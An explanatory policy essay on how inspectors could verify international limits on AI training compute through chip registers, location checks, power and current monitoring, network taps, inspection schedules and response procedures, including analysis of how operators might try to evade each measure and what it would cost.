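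A genuine serial number may not be enough to trace a chip's route. In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters found a serial number in loan documents from a Shanghai data center. It belonged to a rack with 72 restricted NVIDIA accelerators. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes how they entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack. Gigabyte would not say who bought it. Inspectors would need a record of every sale and resale to find out where the rack left the legal market.

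### Borrowing from another declared site

A nuclear plant with missing material might borrow some from another plant for an inspection, and inspectors would then verify the same material at both sites. The IAEA counters this by inspecting both plants simultaneously or within a short time of each other.

This trick is harder with accelerators, because an inspector who reads the identity stored in each chip would notice the same identity at two sites. A loan between visits is more likely. Suppose site B has 8,000 declared accelerators and lends them to site A, the data center in the example. During the loan, A has 8,000 more accelerators than it declared and B has 8,000 fewer, so a full count at either site would expose the loan. To hide it from inspectors at B, the operator would have to fill the racks there with replicas, and testing whether the chips work would reveal the replicas.

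Simultaneous visits can make such a loan easier. If inspectors visit both sites on the same known day each quarter, the operator has 91 days between visits. If they visit B halfway between their visits to A, the longest gap between visits to either site is about 46 days, barely enough for the 42-day change and transport in both directions. With 20 random visits a year to each site, always visiting both together would raise the operator's chance of escaping detection from about 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

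Simultaneous visits are still useful when news of an inspection at one site could warn staff at the other. If inspectors arrive at B first, technicians at A can start loading trucks before inspectors get there. An inspecting body could therefore schedule most visits independently and occasionally send teams to several sites at the same hour.

### Chip location checks in 2026

Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. The reply cannot travel faster than light, which gives a limit on the distance:

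greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If the reply arrives after one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the method does not reveal an exact position and would not expose the data on the chip. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without obtaining its secret key or planting a device that has one.

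Location checks can place a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip has moved to another region, but the checks would miss a loan between two neighboring data centers.

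CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends these checks as the most robust remote method, with physical inspections to follow up on leads. It also recommends that one body keep track of where every chip should be, even after several sales, and that an independent organization run the servers that measure the delay. It says the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a more optimistic estimate of less than $1 million to set up and run a software-only system for several years.

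US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such measures for exported chips. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress still had to pass. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

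Under that version, location checks are only one option, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would also qualify. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that periodic audits need not be random, so a buyer could move chips before an expected one.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the act's tracking requirements untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says NVIDIA representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

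On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its accelerators must install its Fleet Intelligence software. NVIDIA describes the software as a small program on each server that reports the server's inventory and condition and uses cryptography to check the accelerators' integrity. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 accelerators and that NVIDIA also plans physical checks after delivery. NVIDIA has not disclosed a start date or any penalties. Even if all the covered accelerators were frontier AI chips, they would make up about half a per cent of the 20.2 million such chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide.

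These rules are meant to stop smuggling, so neither the act nor NVIDIA's new requirement covers accelerators that American companies use in the United States. A treaty would have to include them. Avellar and Grunewald note that location checks reveal little while chips are in transit or storage, so a treaty would also need a rule for chips that stop responding. An operator could keep borrowed accelerators offline throughout the run, but inspectors who checked daily would notice that 8,000 had stopped responding.

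The operator might try to avoid this alarm by reporting the accelerators as broken a few at a time. At the fault rate used earlier, a state with two million accelerators would replace about 9,000 a year. Another 8,000 reported failures would nearly double that, and inspectors could ask to see the broken chips.

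## Continuous measurement of what the chips are doing

Seals and chip registers can show that accelerators have moved, but not what they compute. Sensors on the power supply, on the network or inside the chips could detect a training run in progress. In the earlier example, an alarm within a day of the run's start would reach inspectors on day 8 of the 42-day exposure window, four weeks before the model is finished.

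| Sensor | Where it sits | Signal from training | Whose hardware inspectors must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | On the supply cables of a building or a row of racks | Power rises and falls about once a second | Their own |
| Fast current probe | Around the power cable of one accelerator | A finer pattern, with a dip when the chip updates the weights | Their own |
| On-chip counters | Inside each accelerator | Typical combinations of power, memory use and temperature | The chip and the software that reads it |
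| Network tap, a device that copies traffic | On the cables leaving a group of servers | Heavy exchanges between groups, or traffic that the declared work cannot explain | Devices from both sides that check each other |

### The rhythm of a training run

In a large training run, thousands of accelerators compute at the same time and then exchange results before any of them can continue. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements to model this cycle. Each cycle lasts about a second, computing takes up 55 to 80 per cent of that time, and power draw falls by roughly 30 per cent during the exchange.

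Inference has no such common rhythm, because requests constantly join and leave the queue. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers which found that the simultaneous peaks of training left about 3 per cent headroom in the power supply, compared with about 21 per cent for inference.

The rhythm is not perfectly steady because every cycle waits for the slowest chip. One overheated accelerator or congested cable can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 per cent when it typically drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

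They therefore borrowed a method from sonar for following a tone that changes pitch. Their program divides five minutes of meter readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second stands out from the others. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) / number of frames

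A training run produces a path that stays well above the background. The program also finds a best path through inference readings, but that path only links chance peaks. In one example, the inference path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

The simulated data center handled either inference or one large training run, with several small training jobs in the background in both cases. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 per cent of five-minute windows without the large run caused a false alarm. If the operator did not try to hide the run, the method detected it in at least 96 per cent of windows, within four percentage points of the theoretical best. It also worked when the large run accounted for only a fifth of the computing load.

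The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 per cent. A utility meter that records consumption every 15 minutes would be far too slow. The minimum of two readings a second assumes that the meter has no filter that removes fast variations. With a sharp filter, it would need about 3.4 readings a second.

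### Detection over a day and the cost of hiding

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but a day has 288 five-minute windows, so each site would produce about three false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to combine many windows before acting. Kimpson and colleagues do this by comparing each new score with those of 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large training run. If p is roughly the share of these windows that score at least as high, the new window contributes a factor:

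factor = 1 / (2 × √p)

The program multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A score that only one in 100 harmless windows would reach gives a factor of 5, and five such scores in a row (25 minutes) are enough for an alarm. A score that more than a quarter of harmless windows would reach gives a factor below 1, which reduces the product.

In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, this test raised three false alarms, close to the intended rate of 0.1 per cent. If inspectors restarted the test every day at 100 data centers, the intended rate would produce about 37 false alarms a year. Inspectors could plausibly investigate that many, though a real site might produce more false alarms than a simulated one.

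Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who knew how the method worked and tried to defeat it. They tested eight kinds of concealment at 46 settings, and the method still detected the run in at least 95 per cent of windows at 43 of them. The strongest kind, which they tried in two versions, hid up to 73 per cent of windows. The table shows how many of these runs the combined test caught, and how much more computation the operator needed to train an equally good model.

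| Version of the strongest concealment | Caught within an hour | Within six hours | Within a day | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 68% | 100% | 100% | 267% |
| Second | 44% | 75% | 87% | 93% |

The second version is better for the operator in both respects. For nearly all of the 13 per cent of runs that escaped detection, the evidence did not build up over time, so this test would not catch them however long inspectors watched. But if the operator in the example needed 93 per cent more computation, training on 10,000 accelerators would take 56 days instead of 29. The exposure window would grow from 42 to 69 days, giving visiting inspectors more time to find the hardware.

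The overhead of hiding is uncertain. Kimpson and colleagues measured it by training a model with 30 million weights, and frontier models have thousands of times as many. They leave open whether the overhead would be as large at that scale, and whether an operator could reduce it with a method they did not test.

The detection rates are also uncertain, because all the power readings came from a simulation. Data center operators do not share measurements of whole facilities, and Kimpson and colleagues had no large cluster to measure. Their model of training follows published data, but they built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real readings. They could not measure a single accelerator in place of a cluster, because it has no others to wait for. On one NVIDIA A100, an older chip, the rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4 per cent.

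The method also works only for synchronous training, in which all the chips wait for one another in every cycle, and only when the rhythm falls within the range it searches. Equipment that smooths a data center's load to protect the grid could remove the signal before it reached the building's main meter. Inspectors would then need another meter between that equipment and the chips.

Even a correct detection shows only that something in the building follows a regular cycle. Other programs that repeat a calculation, large batches of inference, and the circuits that control a chip's power can all trigger the alarm. Permitted small training runs would trigger it too. The alarm is therefore a reason to send inspectors, who could count the accelerators.

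### Probes and counters on single accelerators

Sensors closer to the chip pick up more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other programs, at ten million readings a second. From these, a classifier (a program that learns to sort examples) distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on.

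The clearest sign of training was the weight update. This step mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip draws less power than during the rest of the cycle.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training in four disguises. They tested the classifier on each disguise after showing it examples of the other three. It recognized three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the AI model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

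Accelerators also have built-in counters that can be used to detect training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of them, including power, temperature and memory use, read once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip. Its classifier identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and it also worked on types of chip it had not learned from.

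Accuracy fell to an average of about 92 per cent when the training was disguised in ways that were new to the classifier. It dropped to between 43 and 87 per cent for disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Disguised runs spread over several accelerators were easier to recognize, at 99.6 per cent or more, but the largest group had only eight chips.

These counters cost nothing to read, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that the operator could report invented values, or old readings from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need a protected way to read the counters, signatures on every message and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring software. Inspectors would still have to trust the chip maker. With a current probe, they can rely on their own equipment, but they must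 install and guard it in the operator's servers.

A third approach records a chip's current during its declared work and then flags anything different, so inspectors do not need to know what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 2,000 accelerators would receive about 5,500 false alarms a day, so they would again have to combine evidence from many chips.

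The recording of permitted work has to be accurate. If it omits a declared task altogether, the monitor raises constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. Other faults in the recording can make the monitor silently miss training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several sessions and later test the monitor on known training runs.

### Added accelerators and unmetered cables

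Inspectors may be able to detect added hardware by measuring power, without having to recognize training. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the 2,000 declared H100s in the example draw at most about 2.6 megawatts. With the 8,000 added chips, the maximum rises to about 13 megawatts. Even a slow meter would register a load higher than the declared chips could draw.

Total power is much less useful if the operator misuses declared chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy an A100 needs for one operation varies 25-fold, mostly because of the number format. They calculated that a reading of total energy could fail to rule out hidden computation equal to up to 116% of the chip's capacity in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip works faster in simpler formats. In a practical test, they hid computation equal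 to 41% of that capacity.

Inspectors could reduce the upper limit to about 0.34 by repeating the declared work on their own hardware, but only if they knew the clock speed of the operator's chips. Kimpson and colleagues know of no method ready for use that would reliably give inspectors that speed. Further assumptions about what the operator might be hiding lower the limit to 0.059.

Total power may also look normal if the operator replaces declared accelerators with newer ones, but the once-a-second rhythm should still appear if the new chips are training. Fast metering is therefore most useful when the chip count and total power both look normal.

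None of these measurements covers electricity that bypasses the sensor. Kimpson's probe, for example, measured the current in the accelerator's power cable but missed what the chip drew through its slot in the server. At the scale of a building, the added racks might draw power from an unmetered source, such as a second grid connection, a generator or a spare circuit. The meter on the declared racks would then correctly show 2.6 megawatts throughout the violation.

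Inspectors could check that the meters cover every supply line as part of design information verification. The state would submit a diagram of the lines, and inspectors would follow each one from its source to the racks and seal unused connections. They could also compare the main meter with the sum of the smaller ones. The cooling plant offers an independent check, because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. If the plant removed 13 megawatts of heat while the meters showed 2.6, a supply line would have to be missing from the diagram.

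### Network taps between states that distrust each other

A network tap can provide evidence of the work the chips are doing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, describes how two rival states could use taps without trusting each other's electronics. The draft is a proposal offered for criticism, and nobody has built the complete system yet.

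The operator would divide its accelerators into groups of perhaps a few hundred, each able to communicate with the outside only through tapped cables. A passive splitter, essentially two strands of glass fused together, would copy the light in a cable to the tap. The tap would turn each batch of data into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the original data.

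Later, the inspectors would choose some hashes at random. The operator would have to load the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data center. These computers would check the data against the hashes, repeat the declared computation and report whether the result matched. The operator would fail the check if the data were missing or produced a different hash.

Small groups suit inference, which can run within a few hundred accelerators. A training run on 10,000 accelerators would have to exchange results between groups, so the tapped cables would carry traffic that inference would not produce. If an agreement also allowed some large training runs, inspectors would need either taps that could handle far more data or a boundary around the whole cluster. The draft suggests that these higher-capacity taps would probably have to record random samples of the traffic.

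Taps have the same coverage problem as power meters. The 8,000 added accelerators could communicate over their own cables without sending anything through the taps on the declared servers. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the sensor cabling, the people who enter, and the devices they handle.

### Keeping secrets and fitting sensors to existing sites

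Detailed measurements can reveal more than inspectors need. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier experiments in which researchers used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's structure, its weights and even text from users. A meter on the whole building that takes two readings a second should reveal far less than a probe that takes ten million. Operators might therefore accept the meter first and allow inspectors to attach probes only after an alarm.

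Another solution is to analyze the readings on site and send out only the result, as researchers have proposed for instruments at enrichment plants. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, confidential data never leaves the building, even encrypted. The operator receives a copy of everything the inspectors' taps send and can recalculate the hashes to check that they contain nothing extra. The operator also retransmits the signal through its own equipment to remove information hidden in its timing or light, and the inspectors' device checks that the message has not changed.

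Both sides also supply computers for the sealed evaluation, and ideally another party supplies a third. No result leaves unless the computers agree. The draft's author thinks it is nearly impossible to build a complex chip that two rival states would both trust. With this arrangement, each state has to trust only its own devices and simple optical parts that both can inspect.

Inspectors could add meters and current probes to existing data centers, since these sensors clamp around cables. Protected on-chip reporting would take longer if it required new chips. The draft aims for taps that could be in use within weeks or months and cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware they monitor, ideally less than 1 per cent. Engineers still have to show that they can split the fastest optical signals reliably, and the draft doesn't settle how to install the taps securely or power them.

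### When a sensor stops reporting

Inspectors should treat a gap in monitoring data as a warning. In the draft, the taps send hashes continuously, so inspectors would notice if an operator disabled one. To avoid a gap, the operator would have to make the tap keep sending plausible hashes that still matched real data when inspectors asked to see that data. A power meter could offer similar protection by sending a signed message every few minutes, even when its readings were normal.

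The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating, but excusing every fault would let the operator blame violations on broken equipment. The draft recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common. It also recommends agreeing on steps that lead from a first query to a fuller investigation, but does not specify them.

An agreement could also limit the total length of outages, since the operator could otherwise spread the training over several short outages. A limit of 24 hours a year would cover only about 3 per cent of the 29 days of training in the example. Once a site exceeded the limit, the operator would have to switch off the accelerators or admit inspectors until the sensors worked again.

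Spare sensors would make such a limit realistic. A meter that is down 1 per cent of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. Two such meters on the same cable would both be down at the same time for less than an hour a year if their failures were unrelated. To keep failures unrelated, inspectors would have to give the meters separate power supplies and data links, and preferably buy them from different makers.

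## Combining visits, monitoring and response into one inspection regime

A declared data center with room for extra accelerators needs both monitoring instruments and visits. The instruments can raise an alarm within days, and inspectors who arrive unannounced can check that the operator has not bypassed the instruments. But an alarm stops a training run only if someone can have the accelerators switched off before training finishes.

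### What the proposals ask for

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which a state can request when it suspects a violation. The comparison lists the measures in each proposal but not how often inspectors would visit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes periodic visits, a permanent presence and challenge inspections as options, but sets no frequency. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest routine visits to the most important sites, also without specifying how often.

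The closest available figure for annual visits comes from the New START nuclear weapons treaty, which Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent. It allowed the United States and Russia 18 on-site inspections a year, too few for even one data center visited 20 times a year.

Scher and colleagues avoid the problem of changes between inspections by asking for continuous verification. Under Article VII of their draft agreement, a technical body chooses verification methods for each declared cluster, such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements or repeat runs of declared work. If no method gives enough assurance, the operator must switch off the accelerators, and inspectors or instruments continuously verify that they stay off.

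The draft also requires states to update their chip registers at least every 90 days, announce any transfer of accelerators 14 days ahead, and wait for approval. Inspectors may watch the move. An unannounced delivery of 8,000 accelerators would therefore be a violation before anyone switched them on. Broken accelerators count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so an operator could not hide borrowed chips by reporting them as faulty.

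Other researchers doubt that today's technology can support continuous verification without inspectors on site. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, each meant to be enough to verify compliance alone. Three are technical: security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblowers, and staff interviews. Routine visits are not a separate layer. Baker and colleagues expect that the layers relying on people could start soonest, and that operators could probably get around the technical ones until engineers solve a long list of problems.

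Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar judgment in *Verification for International AI Governance*, working from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can split training among distant data centers with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly and that armed forces use AI for secret work. They conclude that under these conditions states could not verify rules on data center computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need special verification hardware in the data centers and a separate data center, checked by all sides, where computers could test confidential material without revealing it.

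These differences come partly from the groups' aims. Scher and colleagues accept foreign inspectors beside the chips because they want an agreement that could work soon, while Harack and colleagues accept a delay because they want one that intelligence agencies could tolerate. The treaty record suggests that a body with its own inspectors would use both people and instruments. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

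### Three classes of site

An inspecting body could decide how often to visit each kind of site based on how quickly it could break the limit. The table applies this method to a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its targets and visit numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the proposals.

| Site | Target for detection | Main instruments | Random visits a year | If instruments fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
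| Large cluster with spare power | 7 days after first delivery | Seals on empty racks, door cameras, fast power meter | 12 | Full count within 48 hours, then weekly |
| Small cluster without spare power | 120 days | Power meter, limit on outside connections | 7 | Repair within 14 days, or an extra visit |
| Hall verified as switched off | 1 day | Power meter, seals on circuit breakers and doors | 4 | Disconnect the supply cables, visit within 48 hours |

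The large site is the data center in the earlier example, with 2,000 accelerators in a building that could power 10,000. Inspectors aim to find added hardware before training starts. They would need about 120 random visits a year to have a 90 per cent chance of doing this through visits alone, so the regime has to rely mainly on instruments. Seals and door cameras should detect the delivery on day 1, and the power meter should detect the training run by day 8. If the operator defeated all of these instruments, 12 random visits a year would still give inspectors a 75 per cent chance of arriving during the 42-day exposure window.

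When an instrument and its spare both fail at this site, inspectors count every accelerator and return each week until the repair is complete. It does not matter if the operator knows the dates, because a week is shorter than the changeover time.

A small site with 500 accelerators and no spare power would need about 19 months to reach a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the operator secretly replaced the accelerators with chips four times as fast, the run would take 145 days. Seven random visits a year would give a 90 per cent chance of an inspection in the first 120 days, which would leave 25 days to respond. Inspectors would have to read the identity of each chip to notice the swap. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the faster chips would reach it in two weeks, and the site would need the same treatment as a large one.

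Small sites can also work together. Twenty of them would have 10,000 declared accelerators, enough to finish the run in about a month, and inspectors counting the chips would find nothing wrong. The draft agreement would let the technical body restrict the speed of connections between chips and networks. If Harack and colleagues are right to plan for efficient training across distant sites, that restriction might have to be very tight. Another remedy in the draft is to move small clusters into fewer, larger facilities, where inspectors can monitor them more easily. The clusters' owners would keep using the chips remotely.

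A hall that is switched off but full of accelerators could break the limit fastest, because the operator needs only electricity, not deliveries. With 10,000 H100s installed, the 29-day run could start at once. A running cluster would be easy to detect, since the permitted load is close to zero and even a slow meter would show the difference. If the meter fails, the operator can disconnect the supply cables without interrupting any work. Inspectors still need to visit, because the operator could lend the idle accelerators to another site.

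The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, calls this method technically straightforward but costly, because nobody can use the chips. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the hall would contain more than $300 million of idle accelerators.

### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose that the seals and cameras at the large site fail to reveal the delivery, and the power meter raises an alarm on day 8, one day after training began. The operator will finish the model on day 36, so inspectors and governments have 28 days to find the hardware and have it switched off. In general:

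time available for the response = day training ends − day of the alarm

The table compares two procedures. The first uses the deadlines in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which gives a state five days to explain itself and 24 hours to admit inspectors once an inspection is approved. The draft sets no deadline for the approval or the final decision, so the table assumes three days for each. Under the second procedure, inspectors have a standing right to enter after any alarm, and the operator has agreed in advance to switch off undeclared accelerators as soon as inspectors find them.

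| Step | With the draft's deadlines | With a standing right of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Day 8 | Day 8 |
| Operator's explanation due | Day 13 | Day 9 |
| Governments approve the inspection | Day 16 | Not needed |
| Inspectors enter | Day 17 | Day 10 |
| Inspectors confirm added hardware | Day 18 | Day 11 |
| Accelerators switched off | Day 21 | Day 11 |

Both procedures stop the 29-day run, although the slower one lets the operator complete almost half of it. The fastest operator described earlier needs only 12 days of training and finishes on day 19, two days before the slower procedure ends. The alarm already comes on the first day of training, so a better sensor would not help much, and the procedure itself has to be shorter.

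Scher and colleagues wrote their deadlines for challenge inspections of suspected sites, and they expect continuous verification at declared ones. A regime that replaces resident inspectors with instruments loses their constant access, so it has to give visiting inspectors the right to enter without a new political decision. The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country would be too low to cover alarms, because the power test described earlier would produce about 37 false alarms a year at 100 data centers.

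The approval step would also let either the United States or China block an inspection of its own data centers. The two countries would at first be the only members of the draft's Executive Council, which has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that states have historically not invoked challenge inspections against a violator with a powerful patron. They recommend that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation first.

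Travel also takes time. The draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach every declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Regional teams could keep the whole journey to a day or two. The operator should not be able to tell from the query that inspectors are already on their way, or the crew could start clearing the racks. For suspected sites, the draft addresses this danger by letting officials watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it during the 24 hours before entry.

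After most alarms, inspectors would probably count the declared number of accelerators and find an explanation, such as an unusual batch of permitted work. They would record the cause and adjust the instrument. If they found undeclared accelerators, they would seal them and the attached storage in place so that the operator could not resume the run elsewhere with the same equipment.

An operator might also refuse entry. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so that a state could not stall by arguing about what the chips had computed. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because one switch can cut the power to a whole facility. If the state refused to operate that switch, the options in the draft are sanctions and, in the extreme case, cyberattacks or military strikes on the hardware.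 Inspectors can help governments establish the facts sooner, but they cannot speed up agreement on such measures.

### Visits, inspectors and money

If an agreement covered 200 sites and inspectors visited each one 20 times a year, they would make 4,000 visits a year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the IAEA's work at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. The AI inspectors would therefore make more visits than the IAEA's total activities, at less than a sixth as many sites, though the comparison is rough because an IAEA activity may not correspond exactly to one visit.

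The number of inspectors needed depends on the size of each team and the length of each visit. If four people each spend four days on a visit, including travel and the report, 4,000 visits take 64,000 working days. At 200 working days a year, that requires 320 inspectors, somewhat more than the 280 Shavit gives for the IAEA in 2021. If two people each spent two days on a visit, 80 inspectors would be enough, but a pair would struggle to search every rack and storeroom in a large building.

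The three-class regime would need fewer visits. With 50 large sites, 130 small ones and 20 switched-off halls, inspectors would make 1,590 routine visits a year. Two instrument failures per site would add 400 visits, and false alarms at the large sites would add about 20 more. Making roughly 2,000 visits in total would take 160 inspectors. The inspecting body would also have to employ technicians to install and repair the instruments, which would offset part of the saving.

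There may be far more than 200 sites. If the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips were in sites of 10,000 chips each, there would be 2,000 sites, and visiting each one 20 times a year would take 40,000 visits. The inspecting body would then have to monitor most sites with instruments, or states would have to move their chips into fewer buildings.

Salaries would still be a small cost compared with the hardware. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying all 320 inspectors $500,000 would cost $160 million a year, about half the price of the accelerators at a single site with 10,000 of them. Most inspectors would count hardware and check seals, which doesn't require an AI engineer's skills. The specialists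 who interpret the instruments would be harder to recruit and keep.

### Starting with visits alone

Inspectors with a rack map, a serial-number reader and the right to open every door could start work as soon as states had declared their sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives states 120 days to do this. If an agreement delayed inspections until network taps and secure reporting from inside chips were ready, the data centers could go unchecked for years.

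Visits also provide evidence that instruments cannot. Inspectors can talk to technicians, ask why a storeroom is locked and notice cables that don't appear on the plans. Interviews are one of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification, and inspectors can hold them during any visit.

A new inspectorate would not have 320 people on its first day. With 100 inspectors, it could make 1,250 visits a year, enough to visit 62 sites 20 times each. It could start with the largest sites that have spare power and ask states to keep some other halls switched off until it had more staff. This would require no new technology, but owners would lose the use of the chips in those halls until then.

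Forbidden training on declared accelerators is the one gap in random visits that more staff cannot close. Inspectors could install power meters during their first visits, and these could begin to close the gap before taps or new chips are available. As the instruments proved reliable at a site, the inspecting body could reduce visits there from 20 a year to 12.

### Objections from states and operators

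Operators will object that inspectors who count accelerators also see the network layout. States have a more serious version of this worry, which is that an enemy may use evidence of compliance to learn where to strike. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him.

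Inspectors can reduce this risk by collecting only serial numbers, counts and alarm signals. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites use more automated checks and admit fewer foreigners, though other states may find such exceptions unfair. Harack and colleagues describe a way to monitor chips while hiding their exact location. Inspectors could not make surprise visits to those sites and would have to rely entirely on instruments there.

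The sovereignty objection is harder to answer with a better design. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, but they work for its own government. The missile treaties are a closer precedent, because rival states admitted each other's inspectors to military sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that governments would accept even invasive checks if they believed that superintelligent AI threatened human survival, but concedes that the political will does not exist today. Governments that see a smaller danger may accept only a regime with few visits and simple meters.

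Operators would bear much of the burden, since they would have to interrupt work for counts and leave some accelerators idle. Koopmanschap and Barten expect reliable monitoring to reduce this burden, because permitted work could continue while inspectors verified it. They also expect cheaper monitoring to make states more willing to join.

False alarms could make operators less willing to admit inspectors. An operator who has to admit them every few weeks for no reason will suspect harassment, and inspectors who keep finding nothing may become careless. An automatic visit is less accusatory than one requested by a rival government. The agreement could also require inspectors to recalibrate or replace any instrument that produced more than an agreed number of false alarms. But they should not simply raise the alarm threshold each time, because an operator could then deliberately trigger harmless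 alarms until the threshold was too high to detect a real run.

Better algorithms may weaken the regime more than anything else. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given ability fall by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, the small site with 500 accelerators could train a model in 21 days that would take it 19 months today. Seven visits a year would then be far too few. The draft would restrict research into better training methods. It would also let the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately, for 30 days, while the Executive Council considered the change. An inspecting body could use the same procedure to move small sites into the stricter class.

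Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to remain able to monitor known accelerators as the limit falls, though at a rising cost. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. After the same three years, about 370 accelerators could do what takes 10,000 today, and inspectors visiting declared data centers would not find them if they were kept in an ordinary warehouse.
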